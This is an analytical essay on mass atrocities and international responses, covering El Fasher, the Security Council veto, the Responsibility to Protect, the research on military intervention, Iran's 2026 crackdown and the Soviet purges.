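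The killers' conduct also suggests that they had little fear of exposure. RSF fighters filmed themselves committing atrocities and posted the videos online. One commander boasted on TikTok of having killed 200 people. But RSF men also spent weeks burning and burying bodies, which suggests that some in the force were worried about evidence, or at least about disease.

### How perpetrators hide or discredit the evidence

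Governments can stop most videos from leaving the country by cutting off the internet. Iran did so on 8 January 2026, as its forces were killing protesters. People still sent some footage out through smuggled Starlink satellite internet terminals, though the authorities tried to jam the signals. A shutdown can delay evidence until the killing is over. Shutdowns also hurt businesses, but that matters less to a ruler who does not depend on his subjects' work. In El Fasher, the RSF now controls the Starlink stations, and CJR reports that the remaining residents are afraid to talk.

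Bodies are difficult to hide from satellites because digging leaves marks. Images of El Fasher showed fresh trenches, and clusters of body-like objects that later disappeared. Arab News' *New satellite images suggest ‘mass graves’ in Sudan’s El-Fasher* reports disturbed earth consistent with mass graves at a mosque and a former children's hospital. Moving bodies can still make the dead harder to count and identify. After the Srebrenica massacre, Bosnian Serb forces dug up mass graves with machinery and reburied the remains elsewhere, which left parts of the same body in several graves.

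Convincing synthetic video also lets perpetrators dismiss real footage as fake, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation when the report was in writing, but generally not when there was video. They ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, when fake video was much less convincing, so real video may now be easier to dismiss.

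Cameroon's government tried the same defence in 2018, but it failed because the BBC team matched the video to a real hillside, real buildings and the position of the sun. Forgers can copy all these details from public maps. Planting matching evidence in the archives of several satellite companies would be much harder, so independent images of the same place become more valuable as fakes improve.

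### Who controls the satellites

Much of this evidence depends on one American company. DigitalGlobe supplied images to the Satellite Sentinel Project, and the company's successor, now called Vantor, supplies the images Yale uses. The US government licenses such companies and can restrict what they collect or sell. For more than twenty years, a US law effectively barred American firms from selling images of Israel and the Palestinian territories sharper than two metres per pixel. At that resolution a car is about two pixels long and a body is invisible. The government relaxed the limit in 2020.

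The United States government can restrict the use of commercial satellite images because it buys them and funds research that relies on them. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the American bombing. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. The same year it ended its funding for a Yale lab's work on Ukrainian children taken to Russia.

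If the United States or an ally were the suspect, investigators could therefore lose their best images at short notice. They could buy images from the European company Airbus, or use the European Union's free satellite images, which are too coarse to show a grave. China also has many commercial satellites, but the companies that run them answer to a government that has its own reasons to allow or block a sale.

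China could not keep foreign satellites from photographing Xinjiang, because countries generally accept that satellites may pass over their territory. The BuzzFeed team could see the places blanked out on Baidu's maps only because companies outside China's control had photographed them too.

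## The Responsibility to Protect and the Security Council veto

Governments had more than two years' warning that El Fasher was in danger, but no rule obliged any of them to defend it. In 2005, world leaders had tried to make such inaction harder by endorsing the Responsibility to Protect at a UN summit. But they left decisions about force to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

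### From Srebrenica to the 2005 summit

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the Security Council voted unanimously to withdraw most of the UN's peacekeepers. The next year Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which the Council had declared a safe area, and the Dutch peacekeepers there did not stop them. In 1999 NATO members expected Russia to veto the use of force over the killing in Kosovo, so NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's permission. Kofi Annan, then the UN's secretary-general, asked critics of such interventions how they would respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica.

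In December 2001 an international commission set up by Canada argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect the population, and that this duty passes to other countries if a government can't or won't fulfil it. The commissioners would allow military force only as a last resort, against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, and only with a reasonable chance of success. They acknowledged that this last condition would probably rule out military action against the Council's permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), even if all the other conditions were met.

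The commissioners also asked the permanent members not to veto interventions to protect civilians that a majority supported, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). They made an exception for cases that affected a member's "vital state interests", which each member would presumably judge for itself. Negotiators dropped the request in 2005, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected.

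In paragraphs 138 and 139 of the summit's final document, governments accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its people.

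### What the doctrine obliges states to do

*Implementing the responsibility to protect*, a United Nations report by Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, divides these commitments into three pillars. The first is each state's duty to protect its own population. The second is help from other countries, such as mediation or police training. The third is a timely and decisive response, which can range from diplomacy to force, when a state is manifestly failing to protect its population.

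The summit document is not a treaty. The first pillar mostly restates duties governments already had under international law, but the third lets outsiders decide each case for themselves. Before the summit, the American ambassador, John Bolton, wrote that the United States would not accept any legal obligation to intervene.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 imposes a stronger duty. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled that Serbia had broken the convention by failing to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. By the court's reasoning, a state's duty grows with its influence over the killers, so it is greatest for their patrons. But the ruling came twelve years after the massacre, and the court awarded no compensation. The duty covers only genocide, and it does not allow a state to use otherwise illegal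 force.

### Nine votes and no veto

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected for two-year terms. A resolution on anything but procedure needs at least nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. Abstentions don't block it, so a permanent member can show disapproval and still let it pass. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's "no" generally does not count as a veto if the draft gets fewer than nine votes in favour, since it fails anyway.

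The five permanent members can block Security Council action against themselves or anyone else. Outsiders who want the Council to act against a ruler need all five to agree or abstain, so a single patron among them can prevent it.

The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on proposals for settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Council members have almost always ignored this rule since 1960. Amending the Charter to weaken the veto would require ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five that hold the veto.

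Many draft resolutions never reach a vote because diplomats know that a permanent member will oppose them. A UN panel reported that up to 40,000 civilians may have died in the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, most of them from government shelling. The Council never formally took up the war. Security Council Report lists Sri Lanka, Rwanda and Sudan among the cases in which open or implied threats of a veto prevented meaningful action.

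### Libya, 2011

Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969, funding his government largely from oil revenue. In February 2011 his forces fired on protesters, and rebels soon took Benghazi, the second-largest city. On 26 February the Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and his family, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. His army counter-attacked regardless, and by mid-March it was close to Benghazi. On 17 March he announced on the radio that his troops would come that night and show no mercy to those who resisted, but he promised to spare rebels who laid down their weapons.

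That evening the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. Gaddafi had few allies left, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, which made a veto awkward for Russia and China. Two days later French aircraft destroyed government vehicles outside Benghazi, and the attack on the city failed.

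In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. The rebels rejected an African Union ceasefire plan because it did not remove him. France dropped weapons to them despite the embargo, and Qatar sent arms and soldiers. Tripoli fell in August. In October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled, and rebels caught and killed him. NATO's defenders argued that Libyans could not be safe while Gaddafi commanded an army, but the Council had not voted to overthrow him.

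Nobody knows how many people the intervention saved in Benghazi. President Obama said that waiting one more day could have led to a massacre in the city, which had nearly 700,000 people. The political scientist Alan Kuperman disputed this in 2013, citing Misrata, a city of 400,000, where 257 people died in seven weeks of fighting between government forces and rebels. Only about 3 percent of the wounded there were women or children, which suggests that the army was mainly shooting at fighters. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the evidence did not support the claim that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre of civilians in Benghazi.

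Misrata is an imperfect comparison because the rebels there held out, so it does not show what Gaddafi's men would have done to a rebel city after capturing it. Guards had killed about 1,200 inmates at a Tripoli prison in 1996, so rebels had good reason to doubt his promise of mercy. A UN commission later found that his forces had committed crimes against humanity during the war. An estimate of hundreds or low thousands of deaths seems easier to defend than one of tens of thousands, but anyone with only two days to decide has to give a ruler's threats some weight.

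Russia and China used NATO's intervention in Libya to justify blocking action on Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad's forces were killing protesters. On 4 October 2011 they vetoed a European draft resolution that condemned the violence and warned of possible further measures. Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what NATO had done in Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa, which also had complaints about the intervention, abstained.

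The grievance was probably genuine, but it does not fully explain the vetoes. Russia sold Assad weapons and had a naval base on the Syrian coast. Russia and China had also vetoed draft resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the intervention in Libya.

### Who has vetoed what

These are the full draft resolutions that permanent members had vetoed on four conflicts by early April 2026, counted from Security Council Report and the veto list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*:

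| Subject | Drafts vetoed | By Russia | By China | By the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, since 2011 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Gaza, since October 2023 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ukraine, since 2014 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Myanmar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table leaves out amendments. Russia vetoed two on Ukraine in February 2025, and the United States vetoed one on Gaza in December 2023. Britain and France have not vetoed anything since 1989.

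Few of the draft resolutions on Syria could have led to an intervention like the one in Libya. In 2014, Russia and China vetoed a referral to the International Criminal Court that the other thirteen Council members supported. Russia also ended an inquiry into who was using chemical weapons, and it repeatedly blocked or restricted aid deliveries across Syria's borders. The UN's human rights office estimates that the war killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

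The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. On 18 September 2025 it blocked a draft resolution on Gaza that all ten elected members had proposed. This was its sixth veto of a Gaza ceasefire resolution, according to JURIST's *US blocks UN Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire in Gaza*. The American delegate objected that the text helped Hamas. Two days earlier, a UN commission of inquiry had concluded that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies. Three weeks after the veto, the United States brokered a ceasefire itself. It had much more influence over Israel than the Council did, and the veto let it decide when to use that influence.

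Only one resolution on Myanmar has been vetoed, but its generals have had more protection than that suggests. Nobody put an arms embargo to a vote after the army drove out the Rohingya in 2017 or seized power in 2021, so China and Russia did not have to block one. In December 2022 they allowed a resolution that demanded an end to the violence but imposed no sanctions.

In November 2024, Russia alone vetoed a draft resolution that called on both sides in Sudan's war to stop fighting and protect civilians. The Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher eleven months later. They had already ignored the Council's demand to end their siege of the city, so another resolution might have achieved little without someone to enforce it.

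### How a veto closed the Western Sahara mission

A veto can also end a peacekeeping mission the Council has already approved, because mandates usually run for a fixed period and missions close unless the Council votes to renew them. The UN set up a mission in Western Sahara in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, which wants independence, and to prepare a referendum that never took place.

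On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on the future of the UN mission for Western Sahara that had won 11 votes. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports that a Russian draft to renew the mission unchanged for a year then got only three votes, with 11 abstentions. The mandate expired the next day.

Russia was only partly responsible for the closure of the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the American draft would have closed the mission in April 2027, replaced it with a political one and endorsed Moroccan sovereignty. Russia objected that this set aside the Sahrawi people's right to decide their own future. Neither side would accept the other's draft, and the mission closed because the Council had to act to keep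 it open.

The mission was not there to stop a mass killing, but a veto on renewal can end any force that protects civilians under a temporary mandate. The Council could instead set up missions that continue until it votes to end them. A veto would then keep peacekeepers in place, just as it can keep sanctions in force. But a permanent member that wanted an expiry date could veto the mission at the start.

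### Ways round a veto

When the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can take up the matter. Each of the Assembly's 193 member states has one vote, and none has a veto. Under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, adopted in 1950 during the Korean War, any nine Council members can refer a crisis to an emergency session, and the permanent members can't veto the referral. The Assembly can then recommend sanctions or even force by a two-thirds majority, but it can't compel anyone to act.

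The procedure worked best in 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Council action over the invasion of Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, largely because the United States refused to support the pound while they stayed. Egypt agreed to let the peacekeepers in, but a ruler who was killing his own subjects would be unlikely to agree.

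Since 2022 the Assembly has demanded that Russia leave Ukraine and that the fighting in Gaza stop, but both wars continued. It has had more success with tasks that don't need the accused government's cooperation. In 2016 it set up a body to preserve evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston 2026) argues that the Assembly could also use its own powers to continue some of the work of missions like the one in Western Sahara.

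A rule adopted in April 2022 requires the UN General Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule. Members that cast a veto don't have to explain it, but by early 2026 all of them had chosen to speak.

Vetoes have not become rarer since the debates began. Permanent members vetoed nine full draft resolutions in the four years before the rule and 18 between its adoption and early April 2026. Wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, so there might have been even more vetoes without the rule. But a day of criticism is a small penalty for a government that has decided to protect an ally at war.

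In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 countries support the proposal. A separate code of conduct commits its 130 signatories not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France is the only permanent member that supports the proposal, and only France and Britain have signed the code. France and Britain had already stopped using their vetoes, so their promises have changed little.

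Someone would also have to decide when atrocities were serious enough. France has suggested that the secretary-general could make that decision, perhaps at the request of fifty countries. The lawyer Jennifer Trahan argues that vetoes that block action against atrocities may already be illegal, and proposes that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. A favourable opinion would embarrass a vetoing government, but it would not be binding, and the veto would probably still count.

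### The case for keeping the veto

The UN's founders designed the veto to keep the strongest countries in the organisation and to stop it from going to war with any of them. The League of Nations had failed without the United States. At the founding conference in 1945, the great powers said they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on decisions they had opposed. RAPSI's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026) reports a similar defence by a Russian diplomat, Anna Evstigneeva, who called the veto a guarantee against new global threats.

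If abolishing the veto raised the chance of a nuclear war that killed 500 million people by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 5 million lives, more than in almost any mass killing since 1945. Nobody can estimate the real change in risk. It might be close to zero, because few governments would send troops to fight Russia or the United States even if a majority on the Council voted for war.

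The veto also does not stop great powers from using force without the Council's authorisation. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

This defence applies best to vetoes of the use of force against a permanent member or a close ally that it would fight to protect. It hardly applies to vetoes of food convoys, chemical weapons inspections or the referral of a militia commander to a court. Russia can reply that the Libyan campaign began with a resolution to protect civilians and ended with the ruler's death. That is a reason to write narrower mandates and supervise them more closely, as Brazil proposed in November 2011, but a poor reason to block aid to hungry people in Syria.

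## Threats and uses of military force to stop killing

An army can stop killing whatever the ruler wants, but rulers know that governments seldom risk their own soldiers to save foreigners.

### What makes a threat work

A ruler facing a threat has to guess how likely foreigners are to attack him if he kills, and how likely they are to attack him if he refrains. Call these chances p and q. If an attack would cost him L and the killing would gain him G, he does better to refrain when

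(p − q) × L > G

Suppose a ruler would gain 30 from killing and lose 100 if foreigners attacked, and he expects a 50 percent chance of attack if he kills. If he expects a 10 percent chance of attack even if he refrains, killing adds 40 to his expected loss, which is more than he would gain, so he refrains. If that chance is 30 percent, killing adds only 20, so he goes ahead. The threat is equally credible in both cases, but a ruler who expects an attack anyway has less reason to hold back. Foreigners therefore have to convince him both that killing will put him in danger and that restraint will keep him safe.

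Foreign forces also have to arrive quickly. A massacre can take two days, while ships and aircraft may need weeks to arrive. If the victims are already dead by then, foreigners may see little point in attacking, and a ruler who foresees this will think an attack less likely. Kuperman points out in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that some governments respond to a credible threat by keeping the violence below the level they think would bring an intervention, and blaming militias for the violence that continues. Others kill more, hoping to crush their opponents before outsiders can act.

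Hungary in 1944 is one of the few cases in which warnings probably helped stop a genocide. Germany occupied the country in March. From mid-May, Hungarian gendarmes working with Adolf Eichmann's staff deported about 437,000 Jews in eight weeks, most of them to Auschwitz. In late June President Roosevelt warned Hungary that it would be punished for the deportations, and the pope and the king of Sweden appealed on the Jews' behalf. American planes bombed Budapest heavily on 2 July. Five days later Hungary's regent, Miklós Horthy, ordered the deportations to stop, before the gendarmes had deported the roughly 200,000 Jews who remained in Budapest.

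Horthy had other reasons to stop the deportations. The Allies had landed in Normandy and the Red Army was approaching, so he wanted a way out of the war and a better record to show the winners. He also suspected that the gendarmes gathering in Budapest for the deportations were planning a coup. But the Allied advance also made the warnings more believable. In October the Germans overthrew him, and the Hungarian fascists they put in power murdered thousands of Jews and sent tens of thousands on forced marches. Even so, more than 100,000 of Budapest's Jews survived.

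### Shielding victims, disabling killers and removing rulers

The most direct use of force is to put soldiers between the killers and their victims. In 1991 Saddam Hussein's army crushed an uprising in northern Iraq, and more than a million Kurds fled towards the mountains. American, British and French troops set up a safe haven, which aircraft patrolled, and most of the Kurds who had fled went home. The political scientist Barry Posen, cited in the World Peace Foundation's research review *Atrocity Toolbox* (2016), gives two reasons why this worked. The Gulf War had just wrecked much of Iraq's army, which made the threat behind the haven believable, and the Kurds lived in a compact area. In Bosnia, the UN declared six safe areas but didn't send enough troops to defend them. Attackers struck all six and captured two, including Srebrenica.

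Outsiders can also destroy the weapons and vehicles that killers need, as French aircraft did outside Benghazi in 2011. This works better against a column of tanks than against men with rifles going from house to house. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Serbian forces sped up their campaign in Kosovo, drove out some 800,000 Albanians and killed thousands. The bombing did little to protect them, but it led Milošević to withdraw his troops after 78 days, and most of the refugees returned.

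An invasion can remove the ruler. Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians after 1975, through execution, hunger and overwork. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks. Vietnam's leaders acted mainly because Khmer Rouge troops had been raiding their country and massacring its villagers. China, Pol Pot's patron, retaliated by invading northern Vietnam, and the UN General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat.

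Idi Amin's government in Uganda killed perhaps 300,000 people, though estimates vary widely. In October 1978 his army seized a strip of Tanzania. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, sent troops who drove it out and went on to capture Kampala in April 1979, although Libya had sent troops to defend the city. Amin's overthrow did not end government killings. Milton Obote returned to power in 1980, and his army killed tens of thousands of civilians, possibly many more, while fighting rebels.

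Vietnam probably would not have invaded Cambodia, nor Tanzania Uganda, if Pol Pot and Amin had killed only their own subjects. Both rulers attacked a neighbour with a better army and had no nuclear weapons to deter a counter-attack. A more careful ruler could have avoided being overthrown.

### Which interventions reduce killing

According to the World Peace Foundation, Matthew Krain's 2005 study of military intervention found that only interventions that directly challenged the killers or aided their victims could slow or stop the killing, and that neutral forces did not help. The most recent of the 36 genocides and politicides he studied was Bosnia, which came before the UN routinely ordered its peacekeepers to protect civilians.

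A newer study by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman, covering 1975 to 2008, suggests a much narrower benefit. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*, intervention against the perpetrators appeared to reduce killing when the victims belonged to an ethnic group, but not when they were political opponents. With intervention, the chance that killing in a typical ethnic case would become less severe rose from 16.5 to 22 percent, or about one additional decline for every 18 interventions. Broache and Cronin-Furman suggest that soldiers can more easily tell victims from killers when ethnicity divides them, but they could not test this.

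Foreign troops may need to act differently before killing begins and after. *Delegating Death* (DeMeritt 2015) found that governments were less likely to order killings when foreign troops supported them, but that once killing had begun, fewer people died when foreign troops opposed the government. Hostile intervention before any killing seemed to make it more likely, though that may only reflect the selection problem. A ruler supported by foreign troops may kill less simply because he is in less danger, which does not help subjects who want to remove him.

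*Managing threat, cost, and incentive to kill* (2011), by Jacob Kathman and Reed Wood, looks at how killing changes over time after an intervention. In data from 1955 to 2005, killing increased at first. They had expected this, because it takes time to convince killers that outsiders will stay long enough to make them fail. In the long run, killing fell most after impartial interventions, which contradicts Krain. Nobody has fully explained the difference. Part of the explanation may be that an impartial force does not threaten the killers with defeat, so they have less reason to hurry.

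The evidence for UN peacekeeping is stronger. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013) compared monthly figures for UN personnel and civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. More UN troops and police were associated with fewer killings. They estimated that a conflict would see about 106 civilians killed in a month with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000. Because the UN tends to send peacekeepers to the worse wars, this comparison is more likely to understate their benefit than to overstate it. Erik Melander allowed for this in 2009 and also found that peacekeepers lowered the risk of mass killing.

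But much of this protection is against rebels. In 2019 Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson compared places in Africa with and without peacekeepers nearby, and found that rebels killed fewer civilians where peacekeepers were present, but the difference was not clear for governments. Peacekeepers usually need the government's permission to work in a country. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Peace Operations* covers 129 reports, only nine of them on mass atrocities. It lists the host government's consent or cooperation among the conditions associated with success, along with large numbers of troops and an early start. In March 2022 Malian soldiers and Russian mercenaries killed about 500 people in the town of Moura. The UN had more than 10,000 troops in Mali, but the government kept its investigators out of the town, and in 2023 told the whole mission to leave.

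Most mass killings end without a foreign rescue. In a study of 37 cases cited by the World Peace Foundation, about a third ended because the killers had achieved their goals, a third because the killers lost militarily, and a third because the fighting reached a stalemate and more moderate leaders gained influence. The foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* concludes that how the killing ends usually depends on national politics rather than foreign intervention.

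### Whether the hope of rescue causes killing

Kuperman argues that the prospect of humanitarian intervention creates what economists call moral hazard among groups at risk of mass killing. Insurance against theft has the same effect when it leads a driver to park on a worse street, or a dishonest one to arrange the theft. If the leaders of these groups expect foreigners to protect them, they may start a rebellion that they would otherwise have thought suicidal. Some may even attack the police to provoke a massacre that brings the foreigners in. Help then arrives too late for many of the civilians who suffer the government's revenge.

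Kuperman's argument depends on the fact that governments usually kill in response to a challenge. Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr found that in at least 30 of 44 genocides and politicides between 1943 and 1988, members of the victim group had challenged the state's authority. In his main cases, Bosnia and Kosovo, Kuperman concludes that leaders would not have risked war for independence without expecting foreign help. The gamble succeeded in Kosovo because NATO's air force defeated Serbia, which the rebels could not have done alone.

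Kydd and Straus built a model that includes both this danger and the deterrence that supporters of intervention hope for. As Kydd (2017) describes it in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, the government and the rebels first bargain. If they fail to agree, the government chooses how many atrocities to commit, and then an outsider decides whether to intervene. The threat of intervention can lead the government to commit fewer atrocities. But it also makes war less frightening for the rebels and improves their chances, so they may demand more and bargaining may break down more often.

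The net effect depends on which change is larger. Suppose the chance of war is 20 percent without any prospect of rescue, and a war would bring 50,000 killings, so the expected toll is 10,000. If the prospect of rescue halves the killings in a war but raises the chance of war to 30 percent, the expected toll falls to 7,500. At 40 percent the two effects cancel out, and at 50 percent the expected toll rises to 12,500.

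Kydd and Straus find that outsiders can limit the harm by staying fairly neutral between the two sides and by penalizing the people who order atrocities, for instance through trials, rather than helping the rebels win. They conclude that a stronger commitment to intervene in this way should lower the expected level of atrocities. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* uses a different model and warns that interventions make war more likely when they make it less destructive for everyone.

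Kydd applied this reasoning to Syria, where some American officials wanted to bomb Assad's forces in response to particular atrocities. Such strikes would probably reduce atrocities but might prolong the war, because they would also help the rebels. In Kydd's analysis, strikes do more good when atrocities contribute little to winning and when the rebels care little about civilian deaths. Fear of atrocities was not holding such rebels back, so fewer atrocities would not embolden them much.

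The United States bombed Syrian government targets in April 2017 and April 2018, each time after a chemical attack. The first strike did not prevent the second attack. Large chemical attacks mostly stopped after 2018, but by then Assad was winning. His forces also went on killing civilians with ordinary bombs, which the United States had not threatened to punish.

Kuperman's critics have good replies. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams argued in 2012 that rebellion and mass killing had not become more common after the Cold War, even though intervention had. If the hope of rescue caused many rebellions, they reasoned, both should have increased. Many other things changed in those years, so this does not rule out a smaller effect. To show that oppression seldom leads to rebellion, Kuperman cites a 1995 count in which only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were in serious armed rebellion.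 The count also suggests that few groups were relying on foreign armies.

Kuperman also defines intervention so broadly that it includes condemnation and sanctions. Rebels almost always hope for some foreign sympathy, so it is easy to find evidence of such hopes but hard to show that they were decisive. He accepts that interventions have saved thousands of lives and that the prospect of intervention may have deterred other killings. The moral hazard argument seems right about Kosovo and plausible for some other wars, but it is a poor general explanation of mass killing. It also applies less to unarmed protesters, who have no army that foreigners could help to win.

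### Iran in 2026

Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed and shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike. On 2 January, President Trump wrote that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue if Iran killed them. The group Iran Human Rights had counted 45 dead by 7 January.

The crowds grew on 8 January, after Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called on people to protest. The government cut off the internet, and its forces killed thousands of people that night and the next. The *New York Times* later reported that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered them to crush the protests "by any means necessary". On 13 January Trump urged Iranians to keep protesting and said help was on its way. The next day he said the killing had stopped. By 19 January the government was back in control.

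Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | January–February | 3,117, including about 200 members of the security forces |
| HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency based in the US | 23 February | 7,007 confirmed, with 11,744 cases under review |
| UN special rapporteur on Iran | 22 January | Possibly more than 20,000 |
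| *Time*, from a surgeon's tally of hospital records | 25 January | 30,304 on 8 and 9 January alone |
| Iran International, an exile broadcaster | 25 January | About 36,500 |

The government's figure is almost certainly too low, since HRANA has more than twice as many names. If HRANA confirmed every case under review, its total would be 18,751. Iran International compiled its own list of 6,634 dead and said that fewer than 100 of them were among the 2,986 on the government's list. If both lists are accurate, more than 9,500 people died. The highest figures rest on leaked reports and hospital tallies that outsiders cannot check, and Al Jazeera noted that Iran International had not published the documents it cited. A toll above 10,000 seems likely, but the evidence does not show whether it was closer to 10,000 or 30,000.

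Trump's threat failed to deter mass killing, since nearly all the deaths came after it. The United States had the means to act. It had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and its forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas on 3 January, the day after the threat. But it had no aircraft carrier near Iran that week, and the killing took two nights. Iran's rulers also had reason to think that the United States or Israel might bomb them again over the nuclear programme however they treated protesters, so restraint offered them little safety. They were also afraid of losing power, probably more than they were of another round of air strikes.

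The protests were already five days old when Trump made the threat, and Pahlavi's appeal is a more obvious reason for the crowds of 8 January. Some people nevertheless think the threat made things worse, either by drawing protesters into danger or by making the government act faster. Khamenei blamed Trump for the deaths and described the leaders of the unrest as tied to America and Israel. Trump's promise that help was coming could not have caused killings that had already happened, but it may have encouraged people to risk their lives afterwards.

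The government may not have needed provocation either. It killed at least 300 protesters in 2019, and a former interior ministry official told Iran International that the government had been preparing for a massacre of this kind since 2022, choosing positions for snipers and training men to kill. The threat might still have affected the timing or scale of the killing, but nobody outside the government has the records that would show whether it did.

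The threat may have worked, but late. The shooting did subside before Trump announced that it had stopped, but by then most of the survivors had left the streets, and the government had less reason to shoot. The threat is more likely to have helped prisoners. Trump said Iran had called off more than 800 hangings under American pressure. Iran's top prosecutor called this completely false, though the authorities did postpone the execution of at least one protester, Erfan Soltani, whose family had expected him to die on 14 January. Iran has since executed others over the protests.

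The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, seven weeks after the worst of the killing. Trump encouraged Iranians to take over their government, but the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme had continued, and the two governments might well have attacked without the massacre. The bombing came too late to protect the protesters, killed other civilians and left the Islamic Republic in power. Other rulers could take the attack as a warning against killing protesters, but they could equally conclude that Iran's leaders would have been bombed anyway and that crushing the protests first spared them an uprising during the war.

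## Foreign responses to mass repression by great powers, from the Soviet purges to Xinjiang

The United States could bomb Iran in February 2026 partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons. When China, which has them, detained an estimated one million people in Xinjiang, no government proposed a military response, and few were willing to risk much trade.

### How size protects a government

Nuclear weapons protect a ruler from invasion by countries that want to stop his repression, and invasion is often the only way to stop a ruler who won't change his mind. No country has invaded a nuclear power to stop it killing its own people, and the rulers of such a power can be nearly certain that none will. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every use of force. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for months from August 2024 without a nuclear response, but Ukraine was fighting for its own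 survival.

A country's large market makes sanctions against it expensive and divides the governments that might impose them. In April 1997 France declined to sponsor a UN resolution criticising China's human rights record, although it had backed earlier ones. Denmark sponsored it, China warned Denmark that relations would suffer, and the resolution failed. The next month President Jacques Chirac visited Beijing and returned with an order for 30 Airbus aircraft.

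A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action there. In UN bodies without a veto, it can still win votes from smaller countries that want its loans, weapons or trade.

Great powers also tend to depend less on the people they repress. Uyghurs make up under 1 percent of China's population, and Chechens made up under 1 percent of Russia's in the 1990s, so neither economy depended much on them. In the earlier model, a fairly small penalty can protect a minority of that size, but foreigners have seldom threatened great powers with even a small one.

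### The Soviet famine and purges

Famine killed between 5 and 9 million people in the Soviet Union in 1932 and 1933, including about 4 million in Ukraine and more than a million in Kazakhstan. Stalin's government seized grain from starving villages and stopped peasants from leaving to look for food. It exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain in 1933, enough to feed more than 8 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the peasants to die or accepted their deaths.

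Foreign governments knew about the famine at the time from their diplomats, but the public had less reliable information. The Welsh journalist Gareth Jones described starving villages at a press conference in Berlin in March 1933, and Walter Duranty of the *New York Times* contradicted him within days.

Britain did embargo about 80 percent of its Soviet imports that spring, but in response to the arrest of six British engineers on charges of spying and sabotage. A Soviet court had sent two of them to prison. Moscow released both within ten weeks, and Britain lifted the embargo. Releasing two foreign prisoners was easier than ending the grain seizures would have been, because the seizures were central to Stalin's economic plans.

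The United States recognised the Soviet government in November 1933, and the League of Nations admitted it in September 1934. Western governments wanted a counterweight to Germany and Japan, and in the Depression their manufacturers wanted Soviet orders.

Stalin's purges peaked in 1937 and 1938, when the secret police shot about 680,000 people, according to their own records. Foreigners knew less about these killings than about the famine. They could attend the show trials of prominent communists, and the American ambassador, Joseph Davies, thought most of the defendants guilty. The mass shootings of ordinary people were secret, and their scale became clear only when the archives opened decades later. On 4 August 1937, the day before the largest campaign of shootings began, the United States signed an agreement that gave Soviet goods its normal tariff rates.

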